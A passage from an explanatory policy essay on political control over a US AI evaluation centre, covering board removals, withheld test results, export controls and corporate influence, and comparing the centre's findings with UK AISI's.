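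Establishing a board in law may not prevent this kind of intervention. Members of the National Science Foundation's board have six-year terms by law, but in April 2026 the White House removed all of them at once, leaving the foundation with no board, director or deputy director (Times Higher Education, *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull*, 2026).

### What governments are entitled to decide

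Voters can remove a government but not a panel of scientists, which is a good reason to let ministers decide what an institute studies. Kyle's decision to put crime ahead of bias was open to criticism, but he announced it publicly under his own name, as Lutnick did with the centre's mission. Most people would accept either decision as ordinary politics, even if they disagreed with it.

Control over results is harder to defend, because the public needs them to judge the government's choices. If an administration tells a centre to study cyberattacks and then withholds the centre's findings about American models, voters can't tell whether the priority was sensible or whether the government acted on them.

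Some results are too dangerous to publish. A description of how a model broke into a particular kind of power station would help attackers more than voters. The centre could then publish the model's name, the type of danger and the date of the test, and give the details only to people with clearance. UK AISI does something similar with its work on dangerous science.

Closeness to power also has advantages. Transformer reports that the centre tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls of June 2026, and that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. People with influence over the president made the decision among themselves. Moving the centre's leaders into the White House could fix this, because scientists who brief the president privately could have more effect than a report that no official reads. However, the public would have no way of knowing whether the president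 ignored their advice.

### Whether companies gain influence through politicians

The EPA case is the clearest sign that companies may gain influence over public research through politicians. An industry asked for an EPA research programme to lose its influence, and six months later the agency announced that it would close the office that housed the programme. But the administration was cutting staff across the government and might have closed the office anyway.

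For the AI centre, the evidence is thinner.

| Event | What is established or well reported | What is still suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| New mission, June 2025 | The centre serves as industry's main contact point | That this makes its tests more lenient |
| Removal of Burns | The department chose him and soon replaced him | That Anthropic was the reason |
| Halt to reports | The centre's news list has no later assessment of an American model | That officials wanted to spare American companies |
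| Export controls, June 2026 | Business leaders were among those trying to influence the decision | That they affected the centre's findings |
| Reporting to the White House | Unnamed officials describe a plan and a request | That anyone has altered a finding |

Several of these events hurt a leading company. The export controls cut off all of Anthropic's customers from its best models, and Burns apparently lost the job because he had once worked there. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI had called for a stronger centre a week before the halt became public. Political influence could favour one AI company over its competitors, and a company on good terms with the White House might welcome harsh tests of its rivals.

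The companies have better access to the government than the public has. The White House planned to brief Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on its unpublished framework for reviewing advanced models, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported that Trump set up the force a week after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Such access gives companies the opportunity to ask for favours, but it isn't evidence that they asked for the centre's silence.

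Comparing the American centre's findings with UK AISI's could provide better evidence, since both test some of the same models. Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses discovered by UK AISI and none discovered by the centre. The centre has less than a third of UK AISI's staff, so it may have found nothing. It may instead have found weaknesses that the companies did not credit to it, or that officials wanted to keep quiet. If the centre published even the number of weaknesses it had reported to each company, outsiders could begin to rule out some of these explanations.
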